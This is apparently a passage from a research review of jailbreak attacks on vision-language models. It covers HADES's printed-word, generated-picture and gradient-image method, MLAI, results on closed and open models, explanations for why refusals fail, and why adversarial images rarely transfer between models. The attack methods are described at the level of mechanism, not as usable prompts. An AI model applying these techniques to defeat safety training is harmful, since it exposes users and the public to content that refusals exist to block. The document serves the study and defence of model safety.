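| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.9% | 26.1% | 54.1% | 68.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (LoRA) | 28.9% | 26.7% | 51.7% | 62.8% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.1% | 8.7% | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.5% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4V | 1.1% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 7.2% |

A blank image raised LLaVA-1.5's rate from 26% to 54%, and the picture's content added another 14 percentage points, for a total rise of 42. An optimised image on LLaVA-1.5 should therefore be compared with 54% rather than 26%, but many attack papers don't report this baseline. On GPT-4V, a blank image lowered the rate by only about one point, or seven instructions.

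Gemini Pro Vision's rate of zero harmful replies without an image is suspicious, because it holds in all five categories even though the text-only Gemini Pro gave harmful replies 7.5% of the time. The service may have handled requests without an image differently, in which case the 23-point rise with a blank image is an overestimate of the image's effect.

Li and colleagues conclude that refusals weaken more when developers train more of the language model's weights on images. MiniGPT-4's developers left the language model frozen, while MiniGPT-v2's developers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Both models use Llama-2-Chat, so comparing them is fairer than comparing MiniGPT-4 with LLaVA-1.5, because LLaVA-1.5's language model complied with 29% of the instructions to begin with. With a harmful picture, MiniGPT-4 gave harmful replies about half as often as MiniGPT-v2.

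But these two models also differ in other ways. The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 are a better comparison, because training updated all the language-model weights in one and used LoRA in the other. The gap between them is only 5 points with a harmful picture, 2 with a blank image and 0 with text alone. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Training damage can't be the whole explanation either. A harmful picture raised MiniGPT-4's rate from 2.8% to 23.5% even though its language model's weights were unchanged. Some of the weakness must come from how the language model responds to image vectors that its safety training didn't include.

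### The three parts of HADES

The first part moves the harmful content from the text to the image. The attacker replaces the harmful word in the request with a reference to the image, which shows the word in print. Models learned most of their refusals from text and refuse harmful text most reliably, but the text of this request now looks harmless.

The second part is a generated picture that reinforces the subject. GPT-4 repeatedly rewrites the description given to an image generator and uses each picture's caption to score how harmful it is. Attack success rose with each round of rewriting. The picture also provides context, which helps models that can't read the printed word well.

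The third part is an adversarial image, optimised to make the model begin its reply affirmatively, with no limit on how far its pixels can change. One image covers a whole category of requests.

HADES joins the three images into one, so the model's reply is

y = M(x_adv ⊕ x_pic ⊕ x_word, t′)

where M is the VLM, ⊕ means placing images together in a single picture, and t′ is the request without its harmful word. Only x_adv comes from a gradient search. Its objective, like that of imgJP, pairs harmful requests with affirmative openings, and the requests still contain their harmful words. Neither x_pic nor x_word appears in this objective, so the search prepares the image for a different situation from the one in which the attacker uses it. Song and colleagues found that an image and a text optimised together did better than the same two parts made separately. The gradient part of HADES might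 likewise contribute more if the search included the other two images.

### How much the gradient part adds

Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The third LLaVA model in this table uses Llama-2-Chat, which refuses far more often than the Vicuna model in LLaVA-1.5.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 (LoRA) | LLaVA (Llama 2) | Gemini Pro Vision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full request and printed word | 65.6% | 62.1% | 31.1% | 34.4% | 1.7% |
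| Harmful word removed from the text | 58.1% | 48.0% | 37.6% | 51.3% | 3.2% |
| Generated picture added | 78.5% | 78.9% | 64.9% | 71.6% | 15.1% |
| Optimised image added | 90.3% | 88.9% | 82.5% | – | – |

The optimised image adds 11.7, 10.0 and 17.6 points on the three LLaVA models, while the generated picture adds between 20 and 31. The optimised image was added last, when fewer failures remained, so its smaller gain doesn't show that the gradient contributes less. It removed about half of the remaining failures on each model. On LLaVA-1.5 it raised success on self-harm requests from 62% to 89%, but hardly changed success on violence requests, which was already at 94%.

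How much each part of HADES appears to add depends heavily on the order in which the parts are added. Li and colleagues also tested an older attack that uses only an optimised image. On LLaVA-1.5 it succeeded on an average of 83% of requests, ranging from 75 to 89% by category. All of HADES's other parts together reached 78.5%, and adding them to an optimised image raises the success rate by only about 7 points. On this model, an attacker who already has the gradient therefore gains fairly little from those other parts.

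The numbers are close to what two independent attacks would produce. With a blank image, 45.9% of requests fail on LLaVA-1.5. The printed word and generated picture reduce this to 21.5%, and the older optimised image reduces it to 16.9%. If the effects were independent, using both should leave

45.9% × (21.5 / 45.9) × (16.9 / 45.9) ≈ 7.9%

of requests failing, and HADES left 9.7%. Its parts therefore seem to overlap slightly instead of strengthening each other.

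One team's results in the ATLAS Challenge, a jailbreak competition, look similar (*Pushing the Limits of Safety*, 2025). Gradient optimisation alone succeeded 72.8% of the time, a hand-designed disguise alone 64.6%, and both together 91.6%. At least one of two independent attacks with those rates would succeed about 90% of the time, assuming the model refused nearly everything without an attack. The combined gain is larger than in HADES mainly because each part was weaker alone.

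Another comparison shows a larger advantage for one hybrid attack, JPS, but the text instruction it generates may account for most of it. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested several white-box attacks on MiniGPT-4 and required successful replies to be harmful, relevant and reasonably detailed. JPS, which pairs its instruction with an optimised image, succeeded 62.9% of the time. Attacks that used only an optimised image ranged from 15.4% to 47.9%, and UMK reached 37.1%. However, Chen and colleagues had found that JPS worked almost as well on MiniGPT-4 without its adversarial image.

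Li and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 to refuse harmful printed words and harmful pictures. On instructions held back from this training, the success rate of HADES without its optimised image fell from 79.2% to 6.7%, and that of the full attack fell from 89.5% to 5.1%. Adding an optimised image no longer helped, even though the training data contained none. This might mean that the optimised image only helps if the model first accepts the other parts of the attack. But they don't report optimising a new image against the retrained model, and an image optimised for the original weights may not have suited the new ones.

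### What success on closed models means

Li and colleagues summarise HADES with two success rates, 90.26% on LLaVA-1.5 and 71.60% on Gemini Pro Vision, but these come from different attacks. The researchers could not calculate a gradient without the weights of Gemini or GPT-4V, so they left out the optimised image for those models. The 71.60% therefore comes from a black-box attack that anyone with access to the service could have tried.

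At the same stage, LLaVA-1.5 reached 78.5%, only 7 points more than Gemini. So Gemini was nearly as easy to jailbreak this way as a small open model, while GPT-4V, at 15.1%, was much harder. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Li and colleagues let the open models retry until they named the printed word, up to a limit.

Removing the harmful word from the text made the attack more effective against Gemini but less effective against LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues give two reasons. LLaVA-1.5 reads printed words poorly, so it often misread the request as harmless. It also refuses relatively few text requests, so removing the word gains little. Gemini reads printed words well and refused more text requests. From this, Li and colleagues predict that the attack will become more effective as models get better at reading images.

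They also sorted the successful replies from the two closed models by how they began. In most, the model followed the instruction immediately, while in some it first read out the printed word or described the picture. They interpret this as a conflict between training a model to follow instructions about images and training it to refuse, and recommend including harmful images in the safety data.

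### When the lowest loss isn't the best

In *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models*, Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2024) optimised the generated picture itself instead of placing an optimised image next to it. Their method, MLAI (short for "multi-loss adversarial images"), generates a picture to fit each of 13 categories of request, then uses gradients to alter it within a budget of 32/255.

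The choice of starting picture mattered considerably. In tests on hate speech and fraud, a blank image raised the success rate substantially. Unrelated pictures added a little more, and pictures that fitted the subject added much more. This supports Li and colleagues' finding that content matters. Li and colleagues made their pictures as harmful as they could, but Hao and colleagues preferred harmless scenes, such as a business meeting for fraud, because they think an openly harmful picture can trigger a refusal.

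Hao and colleagues support this last claim with a single example, whereas Li and colleagues tested theirs on hundreds of instructions. But Li and colleagues did not test pictures that were relevant but harmless, so some of the effect they attribute to harmfulness may come from relevance. A direct test would keep the subject the same and vary only how harmful the picture is.

MLAI's other finding concerns the loss. Attackers normally keep the image with the lowest loss, but Hao and colleagues found that images with a somewhat higher loss often jailbroke the model more reliably. Their explanation is that low points in the loss can be sharp or flat. Suppose that the loss near its lowest point is

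L₀ + ½k · d²

where d is the distance from that point and k measures how steeply the loss rises. If a new request moves the lowest point by a distance s, an image that used to sit exactly there now has a loss of L₀ + ½k · s². With a large k, even a small shift ruins the image. An image in a flatter region can start with a higher loss and still do better on new requests.

This is plausible, but their evidence for it is mixed. In two categories with sharp minima, success stopped rising after about five images, and in two with flat minima it kept rising until about nine. Hao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that flat minima require fewer images. The overfitting that Bailey and colleagues described is a simpler explanation. In their account, a lower loss improves the opening of a reply but not the rest.

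MLAI keeps several images from a range of losses and runs the model on each, rather than picking a single best image. It succeeded on 77.8% of requests on MiniGPT-4, compared with 41.6% for Qi and colleagues' image and 32.7% with no attack. On LLaVA-2 the figures were 82.8%, 58.8% and 39.8%. The MiniGPT-4 averages include five categories, such as financial advice and political lobbying, in which the model complied with at least two-thirds of requests even with no attack. In the other eight, the average was 66% for MLAI, 14% for Qi and colleagues' image and 4% with no attack.

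Using several images also gives MLAI several attempts. When Hao and colleagues added a filter that discards images similar to earlier ones, in effect leaving one attempt, MLAI's success rate on MiniGPT-4 fell by 23%. About 55 to 60% of attacks still succeeded, depending on whether the 23% means percentage points or a proportion. This is well above the 42% for Qi and colleagues' image, so the matching picture probably helps, but repeated attempts account for a large part of MLAI's lead.

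### How HADES has held up

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the full version of HADES, including the gradient part, on six older models with 200 requests from HarmBench. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded 64.5% of the time when scored by GPT-4 and 42.5% when scored by HarmBench's own classifier. Both rates are far below the original 90%, but the requests and judges were different.

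The choice of judge changes the answer to whether a hybrid beats an optimised image. This table gives averages over the six models.

| Attack | GPT-4 as judge | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HADES | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| Qi and colleagues' image, no limit | 44.1% | 39.8% |
| imgJP | 46.1% | 42.1% |

HADES was the most successful of all the attacks tested when GPT-4 scored the responses, but less successful than every attack with only an optimised image when the classifier scored them. Weng and colleagues suspect that models often describe the harmful picture without answering the request, which GPT-4 counts as harmful and the classifier doesn't. If so, much of what HADES adds is of little use to an attacker who wants an answer. The purely optimised images were also at a disadvantage, because Weng and colleagues made many of them on a different model from the one they attacked.

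Later studies mostly treat HADES as a black-box attack. *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 19 newer models with the original 750 instructions, apparently without the gradient-based part. Success rates were below 2% on GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but 27 to 31% on Gemini-2.5-Flash and 42 to 46% on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, depending on the judge. Jia and colleagues, using different requests and their stricter test, measured 24.5% on Gemini-2.5-Flash and 27.6% on ByteDance's Doubao-Seed.

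Both companies' newer models therefore resist the attack better than GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision did, but Google's remain quite vulnerable. Open models vary just as widely. Reza and colleagues measured success rates of at most 3.1% on Qwen3-VL-8B and four sizes of Qwen3.5, 25.5% on Llama-4-Maverick, and 17 to 46% on five sizes of InternVL3.5. Li and colleagues predicted that the attack would get stronger as models got better at reading, but in general it hasn't. Developers may have improved refusals for images faster than reading improved, or trained their models on examples like these, which have been public since 2024.

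An open model with a low rate in these tests may still be vulnerable to an attacker who uses its weights. Rahmatullaev and colleagues' optimised images jailbroke models that otherwise almost never gave unsafe replies.

In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did include the optimised images. They tested six open models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. The table averages the results over the five categories.

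| Model | Generated picture | Printed words added | Optimised image added |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 65.3% | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| OpenVLThinker | 61.9% | 68.7% | 69.5% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 26.4% | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| Vision-R1 | 56.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% |
| LlamaV-o1 | 63.6% | 65.7% | 71.1% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 16.8% | 28.5% | 31.2% |

The optimised image adds 2 points on average, compared with 10 to 18 in the original experiments. Ghosal and colleagues don't say whether they optimised new images for these models. If they reused existing images, the small gain is weak evidence of what an attacker with the weights could achieve.

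The model's training mattered far more in this test. HADES succeeded 19.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 69.1% of the time on R1-Onevision, a version of the same model with extra training in reasoning. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because an attack counted as successful if any of three replies contained harmful content, even if it appeared only in the written reasoning.

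## Which safety measure does each kind of attack exploit?

Ma and colleagues suggest that target-specific, universal and hybrid jailbreaks each exploit a different aspect of a model's safety measures, but they don't say which kind exploits which aspect. This table gives a rough answer.

| | Target-specific | Universal | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker fixes in advance | One output or behaviour, such as an exact sentence | A type of output, such as agreeing openings or hateful sentences | An agreeing opening, plus a printed word or a generated picture |
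| What must generalise | The same output, to new questions | Success, to new harmful requests | Success, to new requests in the same category |
| Which inputs the search optimises | The image | The image, and in UMK a text suffix too | One part of the image |
| Which safeguard gives way | Refusals if the output is forbidden, otherwise none | Refusals, mostly at the start of the reply | Refusals that the model learned from text and applies poorly to images |

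The bottom row says "none" because models aren't trained to refuse to name a website. An image that forces a model to name one therefore controls the output without defeating a refusal.

The rest of that row depends on why refusals fail. Researchers have offered four main explanations: refusals may depend on only the first few words of the response, safety training may not have covered images adequately, images may shift the model's internal state, or images may draw the model's attention away from safety instructions.

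### Are refusals only a few words deep?

Many white-box attacks target only the opening of a reply. This could be enough to jailbreak a model if safety training mainly changes how replies begin, an idea known as shallow safety alignment. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on text-only versions of Llama 2 and Gemma in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

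Starting every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" also made the base models, which had no safety training, much less harmful. The rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% on Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% on Gemma. A base model can evidently continue a refusal once its reply starts with one. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making the first few words of a refusal likely.

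To see whether training really takes this shortcut, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the chat and base models at each position k of a harmful answer:

Dₖ = Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) × log [ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / p₀(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ]

Here x is the request, p is the chat model, p₀ is the base model, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so safety training had changed the later predictions relatively little. Forcing the chat models to begin their replies with longer and longer portions of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate from near zero to over 50%.

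The training data partly explain this pattern. People who write example answers rarely start a harmful one and then refuse. In RLHF, the model's own replies to harmful requests nearly always start with a refusal, so it is hardly ever penalised for what it would write after agreeing. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once a refusal has begun, the model already predicts the rest of it well, so the later words contribute little to the gradient that the model learns from.

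Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made it more robust to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly safety training suppresses each token of a harmful answer, as the drop in log probability from the model without safety training to the model with it. A new training method raised the average drop between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models resisted forced openings better. Even a drop of 3.3 makes a typical harmful token about 27 times less likely, so safety training described as "shallow" still affects later tokens.

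The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also cautions that such findings come from selected models and don't show that safety as a whole is just an added filter. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still calls the safety training of current language models shallow.

For VLMs, this explanation best fits attacks that aim for an agreeing opening, including imgJP, the jailbreak in *Image Hijacks* and the second stage of UMK, but it doesn't explain everything these images do. On two of the models that Rahmatullaev and colleagues tested, an image optimised to produce an agreeing phrase worked about three times as often as starting the reply with that phrase. If only the opening mattered, inserting it directly should have worked at least as well as the image. The explanation fits the universal image that Qi and colleagues optimised on hateful sentences in 2023 even less well, since none of its targets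 was an agreement.

### Models that don't write from left to right

A model like LLaVA chooses the words of its reply in order. Diffusion language models instead start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, so the first words of the reply need not be chosen first. Each prediction takes account of the words on both sides. *GPO-V* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two VLMs of this type, LLaDA-V and LaViDA.

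Pan and colleagues tested the forced opening under the most favourable conditions by writing it directly into the models' replies. It succeeded on only 1.1 to 11.1% of harmful requests, compared with 0.2 to 1.8% without an attack. The models often agreed at first, then refused as the reply became harmful. When Pan and colleagues instead optimised an image with an objective that covered the whole answer, the attack succeeded on 79.5 to 93.2% of requests.

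This comparison changes two things at once, because the forced opening came without an optimised image. In a further test that helps separate them, the researchers optimised an image only to make agreeing words likely. The models again agreed at first and then gradually backed out, so the choice of target seems to matter.

These results support the shallow-alignment explanation for ordinary VLMs. Making a model begin its answer by agreeing is a strong attack only when the model rarely goes on to refuse. The results don't show that diffusion models are safer, since images that targeted the whole answer easily jailbroke them.

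They also suggest that refusals may still depend on an early decision, though not on the first words of the text. Suppressing refusal words at only the first step made them much rarer in the finished answer. But this is one study of two models, and most of its attacks changed the vision encoder's output vectors rather than the pixels. Pan and colleagues report that changing pixels works about as well.

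### Did safety training leave out images?

The second explanation is that models learned to refuse harmful text but never properly learned to refuse the same content in a picture. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) explains its own attacks this way, which convey the harmful part of a request through pictures, for instance as a visual cipher or a riddle.

Hybrid attacks are well suited to exploiting this weakness, and HADES was designed to exploit it. The strongest evidence is that HADES almost stopped working on LLaVA-1.5 after Li and colleagues trained the model to refuse harmful pictures and printed words.

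The same problem affects what models are asked to produce. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Gatys and Palaskar (2026) wrote 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair differed only in whether they asked for a written answer or for a point or box marked on the image. On average, five VLMs refused the point and box requests less often, by 31 to 59 percentage points depending on the type of harm. Safety instructions in the system prompt didn't close the gap. Further training raised refusals of these requests by 77 to 95 percentage points on two models, and by 64 to 85 on a type of harm left out of the training. Models evidently don't extend refusals to a new format automatically, but they can learn to.

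Adding an image doesn't always weaken refusals, although it should if images simply lay outside the safety training. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models, some with their reasoning mode both on and off, for 22 settings in total. A blank image made the model refuse less in 7 settings and more in 10. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of harmful requests without the image and 29.3% with it, while Qwen3-VL-2B went from refusing 40.0% of harmless requests to 74.1%.

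In all 14 settings where refusals of both harmful and harmless requests clearly changed, they rose or fell together. The image mostly changed how readily the model refused, and had less effect on how well its refusals separated harmful requests from harmless ones. An unfamiliar kind of input can therefore make a model either too permissive or too cautious.

Gaps in safety training explain less well why universal images work. VMA made Qwen2-VL comply with almost every harmful request, but similar images also made it refuse harmless ones. A lack of harmful images in the safety data can't explain those refusals.

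### Does the model still recognise the harm?

The third explanation concerns the model's internal state. In one version, described in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025), the image makes a harmful request look like one the model may answer rather than one it should refuse. Wei and colleagues argue instead that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse.

They think the first version relies too heavily on requests with harmless wording and a harmful picture. A model may answer these because it misunderstands the picture, or because the wording has changed. They therefore kept the wording openly harmful, and measured what adding an image did to the model's internal values at the last position before the reply:

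Δh = h(image, text) − h(text)

s = Δh · d

Here h is the list of internal values at one layer, and Δh is the change the image makes to it. The unit vector d points from the average refused request to the average answered one, and s is how far the image moves the request in that direction. Dividing s by the length of Δh gives the cosine of the angle between Δh and d, which is 1 when the whole effect of the image points towards a jailbreak and 0 when none of it does.

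This cosine was typically above 0.3 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.1 for harmless requests. In the middle and later layers, a request's position along d also predicted refusal well. A randomly chosen harmful request that the model answered was further along d than a randomly chosen one that it refused more than 85% of the time. When Wei and colleagues added noise to the harmful pictures, clearer pictures produced larger shifts and higher success rates.

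So far this is correlation, but they also changed the internal values directly while leaving the input alone. On LLaVA-1.5, pushing refused requests along d turned 67.7 to 80.1% of them into jailbreaks, depending on the strength of the push. A push of the same size in a random direction never converted more than 1.6%. Removing the shift cut the success rate on HADES's pictures from 84.9% to 12.4%. This is good evidence that the direction helps control refusal in that model.

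It is weaker evidence that the model recognises the harm. Wei and colleagues infer this partly from the model's clear internal separation of harmless requests from the harmful ones it answered. But the harmless requests came from LLaVA's general training data and the harmful ones from two jailbreak collections, so they also differed in topic, wording and type of picture. Any of these differences could contribute to the separation.

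The other evidence is that many harmful answers contained safety warnings, which the researchers found by searching for set phrases. Phrases such as "illegal" and "unethical" are convincing signs of a warning, but ones like "it is essential to" and "please note that" could just as easily introduce a step in the harmful instructions.

Text-only experiments provide better support. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) forces models to begin with up to 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer. In one set of tests, refusal rates fell to between 0 and 15% as the forced text grew longer. Adding another marker that opens the model's turn raised them to at least 90%, so the model could still use the information it needed to refuse, even deep into a harmful answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) also cites work that found models can represent harm and refusal separately.

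When an image comes after the request, a left-to-right model has already processed the request by the time it reaches the image, so the image can't change the internal values at the request's tokens. Zhang and colleagues still found a clear change in refusals in 14 of 19 such settings. This shows that an image can affect refusal without changing how the model encodes the request. It doesn't show whether the model recognizes the request as harmful, because the model could judge that at a later position, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about this.

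They also edited the internal values of Qwen3-VL-8B, which refuses more often when given a blank image. Adding the image's average effect on these values raised refusals of 100 harmless text-only requests from 44 to 65. When the same requests included the image, removing that effect lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size did little. The edits affected only one position and reproduced about half of the image's effect. Together with the LLaVA-1.5 results, this suggests that images can push a model's internal state towards or away from refusal, depending on the model.

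This explanation is less certain for optimised images, because most of the inputs Wei and colleagues tested were generated pictures and printed words. The full version of HADES includes an optimised image, and removing the shift reduced its success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 76.1% to 11.3%. But the attack's other parts could account for much of that drop.

Wei and colleagues also optimised a single patch that covered the top quarter of HADES's pictures. The patched pictures succeeded on 79% of 100 requests, while the unpatched pictures had succeeded on 84.9% of the full set, so the patch seems to have added nothing. Removing the shift cut the patched pictures' success rate to 12%, but this is therefore weak evidence about optimised images. The explanation has strong support for the non-gradient parts of hybrid attacks, and is plausible but hardly tested for universal images.

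JailBound offers more direct evidence that an attack can work through the model's internal state, because its search targets that state rather than chosen words. Song and colleagues report that their classifiers separated safe from unsafe inputs with 100% accuracy at every layer they tested. They interpret moving an input across the classifiers' boundary as making the model perceive a harmful input as acceptable, while Wei and colleagues conclude the opposite. Song and colleagues' results can't settle the disagreement, because a two-category classifier can't distinguish a request that now looks harmless to the model from one that still looks harmful but gets an answer.

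### Do images distract the model from its safety instructions?

The fourth explanation is that an adversarial image takes attention weight away from the text that tells the model how to behave. *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) found that in its successful attacks, the weight on the system prompt and the formatting markers that show who is speaking fell by about 80%, while the weight on the image roughly quadrupled.

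Raising the weight on this text again, while keeping the same adversarial images, reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen-VL from 88.0% to 26.0%. This is good evidence that the attack depends on diverting attention.

Li, Ren and Zhu designed their images specifically to divert attention from the system prompt, so other attacks may not depend on doing this. An ordinary universal image, made with Qi and colleagues' 2023 method, left strong attention on the system prompt but still succeeded on 68.8% of AdvBench requests on Qwen-VL. Raising the weight on the system prompt may also make the model more cautious whatever the attack. Repeating the intervention on ordinary universal images would help to show whether it does.

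The phrase "safety instructions" is also somewhat misleading. Li, Ren and Zhu acknowledge that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL rely mainly on formatting markers rather than explicit safety rules, so their main result can't be about a model losing track of written rules. They suggest that the markers themselves trigger behavior learned in safety training. This fits the finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* that adding such a marker in the middle of a harmful answer can restore refusals.

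Zhang and colleagues tested the role of attention by preventing the model from attending to a blank image. MiMo-VL refused 93.9% of harmful requests without the image, 67.9% with it, and 96.0% with the image present but attention to it blocked. Blocking also undid part of the image's effect in three other models. This shows that the image's effect depends on attention, but so does almost everything a language model takes from an image, so the result isn't specific evidence of distraction.

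For target-specific attacks, attention explains a different effect. Wang, Liu and colleagues' attack forced the model to produce a sentence unrelated to refusals, and shifting the model's attention to the image helped the attack keep working when the question changed.

### What the search fixes and what it leaves free

The survey's three names describe different aspects of an attack. "Target-specific" refers to the output, "universal" to the range of requests it works on, and "hybrid" to what the attacker combines. One attack can therefore fit all three names. Bailey and colleagues' fixed-sentence image is target-specific, but it also works with almost any question. UMK is universal, but it also optimises both an image and a text. HADES is hybrid, but it also contains an optimised image that works across a category of requests.

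Other researchers classify these attacks differently. Ma and colleagues list HADES as a white-box attack, while Li, Ren and Zhu put it among the methods that don't use gradients, and each description fits one part of HADES.

A clearer way to classify attacks is by what the optimisation fixes and what it leaves free. The general loss needs only one addition, a term c for any material the attacker adds without gradients:

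Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x, c, qᵢ)

When every target yᵢ is the same complete sentence, the whole output is fixed and only the question varies. Success with a harmless sentence shows how much the image controls the output but reveals almost nothing about refusals. If the sentence is toxic, the attack also has to overcome the model's training against such text, though all the harmful content still comes from the attacker.

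If each yᵢ is an agreeing opening that restates the request, the search does not constrain the rest of the answer. The attack then depends on the model to supply the harmful content rather than refuse after the opening. Shallow alignment matters most for such targets. The attack can still fail if the model agrees and then gives a warning or writes nothing more.

Qi and colleagues optimize their universal image to produce hateful sentences, without including a request. This fixes the kind of content but not the task, which would explain why the image increases both compliance and abuse, and why the abuse sometimes replaces the answer.

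The term c makes an attack hybrid. In HADES it includes the printed word and the generated picture, which exploit the weaker safety training on images. HADES's search doesn't use c, so its optimised image is a universal image for one category of requests. Hybrid attacks therefore don't exploit a separate weakness. Retraining a model to refuse harmful pictures might remove what c contributes without making it harder to optimise a new x.

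JailBound doesn't fit this formula, because its search specifies a position in the model's internal state but no words of the reply. It also optimises a new image and suffix for each request. In the survey's terms, it is neither universal nor strictly target-specific, even though it uses gradients on both inputs.

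## Does an attack built on one model work on another?

Most of the attacks described so far target a model whose weights the attacker holds. To jailbreak a closed model, an attacker has to optimise the image on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target, and hope that it transfers. Results for image jailbreaks have been much more mixed than those for two other kinds of attack, which had given good reason to expect transfer. Adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, and in 2023 Zou and colleagues found adversarial suffixes on open language models that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

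### Three related models

Qi and colleagues tested transfer in 2023 with their hateful-sentence images. The table's columns are the targets, and its rows show where the image came from. The figures are the share of toxic outputs in their test of toxic continuations.

| Image optimised on | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
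| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA (Llama 2) | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

Every transferred image made its target more toxic, but how much depended on how closely the two models were related. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both use Vicuna with its weights unchanged, and an image transferred between them achieved 54 to 86% of the increase from a direct attack. LLaVA uses a different language model, and the best image transferred to it achieved only about a quarter of the increase from a direct attack.

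These figures also somewhat overstate how well the attacks transfer, because Qi and colleagues made four images per surrogate, each with a different perturbation budget, and reported whichever did best on each target. The test also didn't require the model to help with anything, so more toxic output doesn't necessarily mean the model was jailbroken.

### A large search that mostly failed

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran a much larger test on more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built themselves. They optimised images to make the models give useful answers to harmful requests, and used Claude 3 Opus to score the replies for being both harmful and helpful.

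The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time, varying the starting image and the set of requests. The models differed in vision encoder, language model, and whether the language model had had safety training. Every image jailbroke the model it was made on, including on new requests, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model.

Next they optimised single images against groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that an image can be varied in too many ways. A 512 × 512 colour image has roughly 10^1,900,000 possible versions, so a search can probably find one that jailbreaks all eight models without finding anything they have in common. If so, restricting the search might improve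 transfer more than adding models.

They found partial transfer in only two situations, both involving near-copies of the surrogate:

- **Extra training data.** Three models started out identical to the surrogate and trained on the same data plus some more. The image raised their scores from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the surrogate.
- **Later checkpoints.** An image made on a model after one pass through its training data still had some effect on later versions of that model. The effect faded with further training. After three passes the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% or so without an attack.

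The attack did not transfer at all to a third kind of near-copy. This model had the same components as the surrogate but went through the usual two-stage training, while the surrogate had skipped the first stage, in which only the projector is trained.

The surrogate and its variants gave the researchers nine very similar models. An image built to attack eight of them together worked on the ninth almost as well as a direct attack would. The exception was the model with the extra training stage, on which the image still had no effect when that model was the ninth. Few attackers have eight near-copies of a company's secret model, so a more realistic target for this kind of transfer is a service that runs a lightly retrained public model.

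Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, only that they failed to find them despite serious effort.

### Is the projector to blame?

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that whether an attack transfers depends on where it acts. Suppose a model's output is w · h, where h is its list of internal values and w is the set of weights applied to them. Suppose a second model gives exactly the same output for every input, but stores its internal values in a rotated form. Any input that works as an attack on the first model must then work on the second.

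Now suppose the attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal values instead. This shifts the first model's output by w · δ and the second model's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If the rotation is random and δ is the best attack of its size on the first model, the effect on the second is on average zero. Its typical size, as a fraction of the effect on the first model, is about

√(2 / (πH))

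where H is the number of internal values. With 4,096 values this is about 1.2%, and half the time the push goes in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image affects a language model more like a change to its internal values than like ordinary input, because each VLM's projector arranges image information in its own way. Consistent with this, no two of the VLMs they compared represented the same pictures similarly after the projector. The attack did transfer when they skipped the image and optimised the vectors that the projector passes to the language model. An outside attacker couldn't use that version, because a hosted service accepts pictures and not vectors, but the result suggests that the projector is an obstacle to transfer. The near-copy that resisted Schaeffer and colleagues' images also suggests this, since it differed from the surrogate mainly in how its projector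 began training.

Unlike images, text doesn't pass through a projector. Gupta and colleagues used GCG to optimise text suffixes on pairs of VLMs from the same collection, then tested them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and were generally higher on models that shared a language model with the pair used to optimise the suffix.
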